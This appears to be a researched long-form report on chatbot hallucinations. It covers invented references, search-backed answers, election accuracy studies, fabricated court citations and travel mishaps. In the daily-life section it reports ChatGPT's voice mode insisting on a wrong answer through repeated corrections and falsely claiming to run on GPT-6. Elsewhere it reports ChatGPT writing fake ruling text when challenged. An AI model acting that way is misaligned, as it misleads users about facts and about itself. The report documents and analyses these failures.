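Test results are more consistent on when chatbots invent things than on how often. The clearest pattern is that chatbots invent more on obscure subjects. Linardon and colleagues tested this by choosing three disorders that differ in how much researchers have written about them. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, in which people fixate on imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Of the real references, 64% were free of errors for depression,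 but only 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

Naser found the same pattern across academic fields. Under the audit's strict matching, 27% of references failed in language technology and AI, where most papers are free online, compared with 50% in structural engineering, where many are behind paywalls. The type of publication also matters. Walters and Wilder found that GPT-4 invented 8% of the books it cited but 70% of the book chapters, although it cited only 23 chapters.

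Pastucha and colleagues report in their abstract that chatbots made fewer errors on more widely cited papers, but their detailed results show a clear link only for the oldest version of ChatGPT. All their topics came from papers with at least 100 citations, so the study had few obscure subjects to compare. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, Grok invented no references on dangerous pressure inside the skull but nine out of ten on each of two other topics. These differences are hard to interpret because the test covered only ten references per topic.

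Chatbots also do worse on recent subjects. All ten models Naser tested failed more often when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for seminal work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The likely reason is similar to that for obscure subjects. Many later works discuss a classic paper, so its title and authors appear often in the training text, while a new paper may appear only once or not at all. Seifi and Seyfi accepted only references from 2020 onwards, which probably raised the rates they found.

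Finally, asking a chatbot for specifics can lead it to invent them. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements tended to have more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often contained unsupported claims. So a user who doesn't ask for references may get a different kind of error, which is harder to check. The study is small, with an average of nine documents for each of its four systems.

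Linardon and colleagues compared prompts asking GPT-4o for a general overview of a disorder with prompts asking for a specialised review of its digital treatments. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 17% of the references in the overview and 46% in the specialised review. For body dysmorphic disorder, the fabrication rate was somewhat higher in the overview. Across all three disorders, the difference between the two types of prompt was small enough to be due to chance.

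Naser found that models gave no references in 3,030 responses to prompts that explicitly told them not to cite papers, and argued that fabrication therefore comes from the prompt and not from the model. The result shows that models obey such an instruction, but it is weak evidence of what they do when a user simply asks a question.

Asking a chatbot for a set number of references seems especially risky. Naser's memory prompts told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that can reliably recall only five can't follow both instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest failure rate in that audit, yet in Jackson and colleagues' test of single facts its hallucination rate was only 26%, among the lower rates at the time. The tests differ in other ways too, but one plausible explanation is that Haiku declines to answer when the prompt allows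 it but invents references when it has to fill a list. Seifi and Seyfi also asked for a fixed number of references with none fabricated, and more than a quarter still did not exist. Someone who wants a reading list would do better to ask for whatever papers the chatbot is sure of, however few.

Asking the same question again can also help, because an invented detail tends to change from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's birthday did. When one of Naser's models gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, the software confirmed it 89% of the time, compared with 29% for references that appeared only once. The 89% figure overstates how well the method works if it includes papers copied from the supplied lists. Repetition can't catch an error the model has learned, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

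## What web search fixes and what it leaves

A chatbot that searches the web makes far fewer errors than one that relies on memory, at least when a page with the answer exists. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, too late to be in the training text of the models they tested. They included football transfers, drug labels and company chiefs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a light model that OpenAI offers to free ChatGPT users, got 23% of the open questions right from memory. With its own web search it got 93.5% right, not counting the questions it declined to answer. This is close to the largest gain search could bring, because the test used only facts that the model could hardly have learned in training.

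Search mostly removes invented facts and references to works that don't exist. But it can also bring false claims from recently published pages into answers, and links can make an unsupported answer look well sourced. Answers can be outdated with or without search.

### From question to linked answer

A search-backed answer takes five steps:

1. The model either starts a search or answers from memory, partly depending on its developer's instructions.
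2. It turns the user's message into one or more short queries.
3. A search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a few lines of text called a snippet.
4. The model opens some of the pages, or none.
5. It writes an answer from the snippets, the opened pages and its own memory, and attaches links.

Chatbots often answer without searching the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched the web in only about 6% of its exchanges, though the share has risen over time. The researchers also sent the same 1,000 real prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek's model on 58%, Grok's on 77% and Claude's on 83%.

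More searching didn't mean better answers. The researchers took the prompts on which each model had searched, had it answer them again without search, and scored both answers for accuracy on a scale up to 5. Search raised GPT's average from 2.8 to 3.5, but Claude's fell from 3.4 to 3.3. This is probably because GPT searched only when it most needed to, while Claude also searched on many prompts it could have answered without searching. Claude's small drop also means little because the scoring was rough. Human raters came within one point of the automatic score only 67–77% of the time.

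A chatbot's search queries are much shorter than the user messages that prompt them, nearly always under 15 words. They can omit a detail that matters, such as the user's county.

A good list of search results helps only if the model reads the pages. In 54% of its searches, Luna opened no page and answered from the snippets. For example, in August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, with a link to an old article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

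Walters and colleagues then gave seven model set-ups identical lists of search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Another test suggests that reading the page helps, though models might also open more pages for easier questions. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the same page into its input.

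Some models gave the old answer they had learned in training, even with the page in their input. A small Chinese model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims. The researchers measured how strongly each layer of its calculation favoured a footballer's old and new clubs. In the failed cases, the new club scored higher partway through, but the old one scored higher in the final layers.

Users who open the link would find most of these errors. When Walters and colleagues asked for a source, 27 of the 33 relevant links given with out-of-date answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers.

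### When the page itself is false

Careful reading doesn't help if the page is wrong. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease, bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

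In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which can lead a chatbot to treat it as real. Others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data ends up in answers. But at least some of the chatbots had probably found the hoax by searching, since the first blog post dates from March 2024 and a few weeks is very little time for a new page to reach the public through training. They didn't invent the disease, and they had nothing to compare the fake papers with because nobody else had written about it.

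The bixonimania hoax also fooled some scientists, who cited the preprints, evidently without reading them. A medical journal later retracted a paper that had done so. Several chatbots began to describe bixonimania correctly once the hoax became widely known. By then, accurate pages about it were online, but a new hoax won't have such pages at first.

### News and elections

The best-known test of search-backed answers is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by public broadcasters that found significant problems in 45% of news answers. Journalists in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around search. A third of the answers had serious sourcing problems. A fifth had major accuracy problems, which include invented and outdated information, so the share with invented facts is much lower than 45%.

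The June 2026 election study by de la Fuente and colleagues separates the kinds of error better. For each of ten US states, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions based on false or disputed claims, in both English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. They first wrote a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible errors in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts assigned the final grades.

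Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Only the inaccurate group includes invented facts, and it also includes other false statements, so at most about 6% of the answers contained an invented fact, and probably fewer.

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
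|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Most of the drop in Spanish came from incomplete answers, but the share of outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%.

Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. In federal elections, Arizona used to give voters five business days after Election Day to fix a ballot signature that didn't match the one on file. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline in at least one language. In November 2026, the old deadline would have fallen on the 10th, two days too late. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard for any of the models to find.

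Answers also depended on how specific the question was. Utah asks voters for four identification digits on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature if the digits are missing. The signature check appeared in 10 of 12 answers to a question about this rule, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail. Users who already know which rule might be a problem therefore get better answers than those who don't.

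Giving many links did not guarantee quality. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed widely in how many links they gave and where those links led. GPT-5.5 gave the fewest, 867, and 95% of them led to government sites. Gemini gave 2,648, and 38% of them did. Only a third of the answers with no links were complete. The researchers think the models had probably not searched for those answers, even though search was available.

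The models did better on the leading questions, rejecting the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirming it in only 1% and 2%. These were mostly well-known claims that journalists had already debunked, so search could find good pages about them.

The study has several limitations. The researchers ran each question only once, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. They chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where errors are more likely. They queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, which can lack the instructions and safeguards of the public apps. They collected Meta's answers by hand, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. They asked no follow-up questions, though a real voter might.

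Results were better on more routine questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of tests that put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 answers.

Google improved partly because, from about 2 February, it often responded to election questions with only a list of links, which left little room for error. ChatGPT continued to write full answers, so its improvement looks real, though the second round covered only three states and the first had covered six. ChatGPT's answers could also be accurate but incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 89% of the time.

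Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This measure is strict on long answers, because a single wrong detail fails them. The questions also went beyond how to vote, so the 36% doesn't contradict the much lower rates in the other two studies.

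In October 2026 the *Washington Post* gave chatbots the harder task of writing a voter guide for a particular resident. It reviewed about 3,000 guides (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*). The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did give a district, it was wrong 22% of the time.

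The 48% that the article's subheading calls an error rate is the share of attempts that gave no district. The two percentages imply that about 41% of attempts gave the right district and 11% gave a wrong one. A voter whose guide has no district at least knows that something is missing, while one with the wrong district may study the wrong candidates. Search is probably a poor tool for this job, because the answer is usually in an official lookup tool that requires an address.

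ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident also included a Senate race that wasn't taking place, and a guide for Wyoming listed candidates in municipal elections as if they were running for federal office. The *Post* usually traced the false information to other AI-generated websites, so search can add one model's false claims to another's answers. Wachter and colleagues had warned that this would happen through training, but it happens much faster through search. For now, few voters are exposed to such errors. Wilkins cites an October survey by Pew in which 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot for election information.

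### Links and references

An answer can be right even if its links don't support it. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of the AI summaries above Google's search results. The AI company Oumi ran the test for the *New York Times*, using short factual questions from SimpleQA. Of 1,609 summaries, 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the linked sources. About a third of the individual claims had no support in those sources.

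An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and the support may have been elsewhere on the page. Oumi did the checking with its own software, and staff reviewed only a small sample by hand. According to The Decoder, Google said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for.

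The test also suggests that answers can become both more accurate and harder to check. Oumi compared Google's older Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but those that were also fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Weak support was already a problem in an earlier study of AI search engines, cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which found that only 51.5% of cited statements had full support.

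*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that 5–18% of the links they cited didn't open. The researchers then looked for each of these dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. They counted links with no archived copy as invented, and these made up 3–13% of all the links cited.

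The paper calls these rates conservative, but they could be too high. The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved counts as invented. The checking software also had trouble with sites that block it. When the researchers used a real browser to open 600 of the links the software couldn't classify, 89% led to a page that was live or merely blocked.

For four of the OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any page behind a failed link, which suggests that the models invented those addresses rather than copying them from search results. "Deep research" modes, which run many searches to produce a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with an average of 4.8% for ordinary search. Google's version, which invented 13.3%, accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

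Dead links are easy to fix. Researchers gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small program that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their answers. The share of links that failed fell below 1% for all three models. But the program can't check whether a working page supports the sentence that cites it.

References to academic papers are harder, because a search result rarely shows every detail. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers, giving them the titles and lead authors and asking for the complete references, with search available. The models got 84% of details such as the year, journal and page numbers right, but only 51% of the references were entirely correct. Only 1.8% of the details were fabricated, while 10% were missing. This fabrication rate can't be compared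 with the rates for references from memory, because the models were given the titles of real papers.

Web search didn't make up for gaps in the models' memory. The models got 93% of citation details right for famous papers, 82% for little-cited ones and 65% for recent ones. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93% for famous papers to 41% for recent ones. For recent papers, Gemini got 83% of the details right, while GPT-5 got 57% and Claude 55%, so the quality of the search makes a large difference.

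The researchers also built a tool that fetches a paper's official record without using a language model. When the models revised their references against these records, the share of fully correct references rose from 51% to 78%. A person who needs a reference for a paper they already know can get the same record from the publisher's website.

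## Invented references: students, readers, libraries and courts

Invented references often make work for other people. Archivists search for the documents, and judges and opposing lawyers try to look up the cases. In most documented incidents, people lost time or were embarrassed. In a few, they lost marks, money or a chance to be heard in court, and one incident involved a murder appeal.

### Libraries and archives

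The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs some of the world's most used research archives. In December 2025, according to Library Learning Space (2026), it warned the public about archive references that come from chatbots. The ICRC's *Important notice* reports that chatbots make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents, and even platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, gives two examples that sound like things the Red Cross would have, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

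The ICRC also felt it had to explain that failure to find a reference doesn't mean it is withholding information. Someone who trusts the chatbot and finds nothing in the archive might well suspect a cover-up, especially if the subject is a war.

The ICRC overstates one point when it says chatbots "cannot indicate that no information exists", since some models often decline to answer. Its archivists still have to deal with the references that other models invent.

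The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, though only some of these contain an invented reference. Sarah Falls, who leads researcher engagement there, told Vergano that the worst requests are for unique documents, because "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book missing from every large catalogue almost certainly isn't real, but a letter may exist in a single copy, in a box that nobody has fully catalogued.

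The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and to disclose any that came from AI. It will also probably limit how long staff spend verifying a request. That would save time on invented letters, but it could hurt people who have only a vague description of a real one.

### A reading list and a history project

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list described the invented books' plots and credited them to real novelists, attributing *Tidewater Dreams* to Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* to Andy Weir. The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia had used AI to make the list for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers, and he admitted that he hadn't checked it. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list.

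Readers spotted the fakes within days. King Features dropped Buscaglia, and the *Sun-Times* said it would not charge subscribers for the edition. Anyone who searched for the Allende novel lost a few minutes. The newspaper's own journalists suffered most of the embarrassment, although they had not written the list.

Schools rarely publish disciplinary cases, and one of the best-documented student cases is public only because the boy's parents sued. He and a classmate at Hingham High School in Massachusetts had to write a script for a short documentary and chose the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as their subject. According to the federal court's ruling in *Harris v. Adams* (2024), they pasted in text from an AI tool made by Grammarly, a writing-software company. The first footnote cited a nonexistent book called *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball*. The third cited a book by "Jane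 Doe", the name Americans use for an unidentified woman.

The school first caught the students through detection software and the script's file history, not the footnotes. The history showed that the boy had spent about 52 minutes on the script, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The school failed both students on two parts of the project, let them start again separately, and gave the boy a Saturday detention. His parents argued that the rules had not clearly banned AI. The judge declined to order the school to change the grade. The invented books helped the school's case because they suggested that the students had copied the text without reading the sources.

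### Why a made-up court case looks real

Judges in the United States and Britain decide cases partly by following earlier rulings, so a lawyer who cites a nonexistent ruling is in effect making up law. The first well-known instance was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for rulings that would help, and it supplied several. The main one was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019).

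Every part of that citation follows a pattern. "F.3d" is the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts, and the numbers before and after it are the volume and the case's first page. The brackets contain the court and the year. A model can fill in each part plausibly, just as it can with a journal reference. Volume 925 has a page 1339, but that page is in the middle of a different case.

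Avianca's lawyers could not find the rulings, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which wrote text for the rulings, and his colleague Peter LoDuca filed excerpts under oath. Six of the rulings were fake, though they named real judges as their authors and cited other cases, some also invented. A close reading of *Varghese* would have raised doubts, because it begins as a wrongful-death claim and turns into a complaint about a missed flight. The judge called its legal analysis "gibberish", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. But Schwartz did not know this area of law, and he testified that he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department".

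In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by fake rulings after the court questioned them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the rulings. Castel listed the harms of fake rulings, starting with the time and money the other side wastes exposing them. He also noted that the lawyers' own defence team had briefly included three of the fake cases in its list of legal authorities before catching the error, an innocent mistake that shows how easily fakes spread.

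Mata lost his case the same day, because he had sued too late.

### How many cases, and whose

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which this was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, counts 2,334 cases as of late November 2026. The United States has the most, partly because its court records are easier to get.

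The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, because decisions can take months to reach the database. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at about 712. The current total, minus the 2026 cases, is 944. If the two totals count the same thing, Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions after that December. Late additions on that scale could erase the drop between the first and third quarters.

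Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), a research team at Princeton University, came to a gloomier conclusion than Charlotin. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, they combined his data with their own and found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number they describe as growing steadily. However, their chart shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall, and it predates the latest figures.

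Their test of the models is more informative. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive models from the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the earliest models, in the GPT-3.5 family, were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. A citation counted as false if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases, so misattributions would add to these rates. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin may be right about the models of 2026.

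In every country with a published breakdown, most of the cases come from people who represent themselves. The American figures below are from Vaquill AI, a legal data company that counted the entries in Charlotin's file in October 2026. The British figures are from the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes suspected and disputed cases. Law360 Canada published the Canadian figures.

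| Country | Cases | People representing themselves | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Canada | 111 | 78% | not given |

Nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI, so these shares don't show that lawyers are more careful. Lawyers are also catching up. Vaquill AI counted 4 American cases involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

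Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". The scale of AI use supports his view. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in over a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. AI-detection software makes mistakes, but even a much lower share would mean a huge number of AI-assisted filings nationwide, very few of which end up in the database.

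On the other hand, the database can include only cases that a judge noticed and wrote about. Law360 Canada points out that fake citations nobody notices go unrecorded. Milder cases can also be missing, because if an opponent points out a fake citation and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, the judge may never mention it. Published cases therefore over-represent those that led to a dispute, and news reports select the most dramatic of those.

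Large penalties are rare even among the published cases. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 list a sum of more than one dollar. These sums, which include orders to pay the other side's legal fees, have a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. In 116 entries, the lawyer faced a professional sanction.

Some of the fee orders come from lawyers' attempts to correct their errors. In a suit against several Nevada brothels, the plaintiff's lawyers, including a team from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, filed a motion containing material invented by AI. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes the judge's account of what followed. When one of the defendants pointed out the errors, the lawyers accused it of quibbling. They later filed a corrected version that still cited a nonexistent case and misattributed a claim to a real one.

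The two citations supported a central argument, that a contract signed under threat is automatically void under Nevada law. The plaintiff's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support this. An invented case can do more harm than a wrong footnote, because there may be no real case to replace it. The judge threw out the filings and ordered the organisation and its former local law firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

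### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves in court have the most to gain from a chatbot, since many of them can't afford a lawyer. They are also badly placed to check what it writes because, according to Liu and colleagues, many don't know AI can invent cases and the best legal databases are expensive.

Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup tool on CourtListener, an archive of American rulings run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The user pastes in a citation and sees which case it belongs to, if any. The tool would have exposed *Varghese* in seconds. It doesn't check whether a real case supports the point it is cited for, and the archive has gaps. In the material that Liu and colleagues used to test AI citation checkers, 132 genuine citations returned no result on CourtListener, so a missing case is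 not necessarily fake.

Canada has a more complete free database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking a case there takes only "a simple search". Yet 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions involved people without lawyers, so free access evidently isn't enough for people who don't know they need to check.

In the Missouri case *Kruse v. Karlen*, Jonathan Karlen had lost a dispute over unpaid wages with a former employee, Molly Kruse, and owed her more than $300,000. He appealed without a lawyer, and 22 of the 24 cases his brief cited did not exist. The other two did not support his points.

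Karlen apologised after the problem was discovered. He said that he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer licensed in California, for less than 1% of a lawyer's normal fee, and that he didn't know the consultant would use AI. If so, a warning on the chatbot's screen couldn't have helped him, because he never saw the chatbot. The court said that he was responsible for what he filed. In February 2024 it dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay Kruse $10,000 towards her legal costs. The appeal had other serious defects, so he might have lost anyway, but Kruse's lawyer still had to answer a brief that relied on invented cases.

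Most people in his position pay less. Later in 2024 a Colorado appeals court ruled against Alim Al-Hamim, a tenant who had used AI to prepare his appeal against his landlords. It chose not to penalise him for this but warned that it might punish future offenders. Charlotin lists the outcome of a Hawaii case from that September as a warning and an order to file a declaration with later submissions. That November, a court in Georgia permanently dismissed a self-represented person's suit but imposed no fine. Such a dismissal can do a litigant far more harm than a fine, though a court may have other reasons for it.

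### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

All of these cases involved invented law, but in 2026 Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, filed invented evidence. He was handling the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. According to a Reuters report, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026), Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, and presumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

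The lawyer's brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, at least one of them a police officer called Michelle Amarillo. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), it also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. In one of the false statements, a man said Sandoval had threatened him, so Sandoval's own defence brief contained made-up evidence against him.

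By Aarons's account, ChatGPT had the transcript to work from, whereas in *Mata* it had only its memory. Having the transcript makes invention less likely, as web search does, but Aarons could have ruled out invention only by comparing the summary with the transcript. He admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law before filing.

In August the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered Aarons to explain the material. At the hearing Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked, "Counsel, do you watch the news?" On 9 September the court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the state's disciplinary board. The justices found that he had shown no remorse and little concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

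The fine is the same as in *Mata*, but far more was at stake. Mata wanted compensation for a sore knee, while Sandoval's appeal may be his best chance of overturning a life sentence. He also couldn't catch the errors himself, because Aarons didn't tell him about them. If the justices had missed them too, they might have weighed testimony that nobody gave. They caught the errors before deciding the appeal, and a public defender took over the case on 2 September. The appeal was still pending when Reuters reported the ruling, so the errors may only have delayed Sandoval's case.

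## Invented facts in daily life: trivia, travel, money and reputations

In court, the other side has a reason to look up every case a lawyer cites, but in daily life no one has that role. If a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong visa rule, the error may go unnoticed until an agent at the airline desk checks it. The known cases are public because someone filmed the error, told a reporter or sued, so they show how false answers cause harm but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

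### Trivia, and why insisting is worse than slipping

On 13 September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three, but the right answer is four. According to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, the chatbot then spelled the word out correctly and still gave three. After repeated corrections it replied "Alright", but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it answered, "No, it's still three."

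He had asked the same voice model the same question in July, on the day OpenAI released the model. That time the answer was two, Dellinger reported in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (2026).

As with the Ds in DEEPSEEK, the likely cause of the miscount is that language models work with tokens rather than letters. But the September conversation also contained what looks like a real invented fact. The voice mode told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, "pretty much" the smartest model available. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that ChatGPT Voice still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model when it needs to but hadn't done so in this case. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have caught this error, whereas anyone who can spell could catch the miscount.

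The mistake about the letter e harmed nobody, but the chatbot's insistence matters more than the mistake, because asking "are you sure?" is the easiest check a user has. That check only works if the chatbot backs down more readily when it is wrong than when it is right. This one kept its answer through about five corrections, even though its own replies contained the evidence against it. ChatGPT had likewise stood by the nonexistent book by Harold Coward, and when Steven Schwartz went back to it for the rulings cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, it made up their text. Husk could count the letters himself, but someone asking about a visa can't check the answer that way and may take the chatbot's firmness as a sign of knowledge, as would be reasonable with a friend.

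Husk asked the OpenAI employee why the voice model doesn't hand a question over when the user objects. The employee called this a "good point". Doing so would probably be the easiest fix, since an objection strongly suggests that something has gone wrong.

Scores on tests of factual knowledge have risen a great deal, and one funny clip of a weaker model can't support Landymore's conclusion that chatbots are as prone to hallucination as ever. The clip is evidence for his other complaint, that users don't know which model they are talking to. Someone who has read that OpenAI's best model rarely makes simple mistakes may be getting answers from a different one.

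### Places that do not exist

In 2025 a local guide in Peru, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard two tourists who were on their way to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They showed him a screenshot with a confident and colourful description of it. He told the BBC that the name joined two places with no relation to the description, according to ZME Science's *Why Trusting AI to Plan Your Vacation Could Be a Total Disaster*. Like a fabricated citation, the canyon was invented from real parts.

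Saueurs recounts in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that tourists had already paid about €140 for transport to a remote country road, with no guide and nowhere to go. They lost the money and perhaps a day, and could have lost much more in the Andes if a guide had not happened to overhear them. The story rests on the guide's account, and the reports don't name the chatbot.

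Saueurs also describes a couple who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up a mountain in Japan. It gave them the wrong operating hours for the ropeway, and they were stuck at the top in the dark. ChatGPT may have invented the hours or taken them from an old timetable or one for another season. The couple couldn't have told which, and the result was the same in any case.

News reports usually group the Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania with the Peruvian canyon, but this recommendation came from a tour company's website, not directly from a chatbot. In July 2025, Tasmania Tours published an article on its site listing the state's seven best hot springs for 2026, including Weldborough. Weldborough is a former tin-mining village that has never had hot springs. An outside marketing firm had produced the article with AI. The tour company's owner said he normally reviewed such posts, but this one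 went up by mistake while he was abroad.

In September, visitors began asking about the springs. Ralphs reports in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* that Kristy Probert, who owns the local pub, told CNN she was soon getting about five phone calls a day, and two or three people a day were turning up in person. One group of 24 drivers from the mainland made a detour. Probert promised free beer to anyone who found the springs. The nearby river is so cold that people wear wetsuits to look for sapphires in it.

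The visitors each lost a few hours, but the company suffered more. It could delete the article but could not remove the news coverage, and it told CNN that the online abuse and the damage to its reputation had been "soul-destroying".

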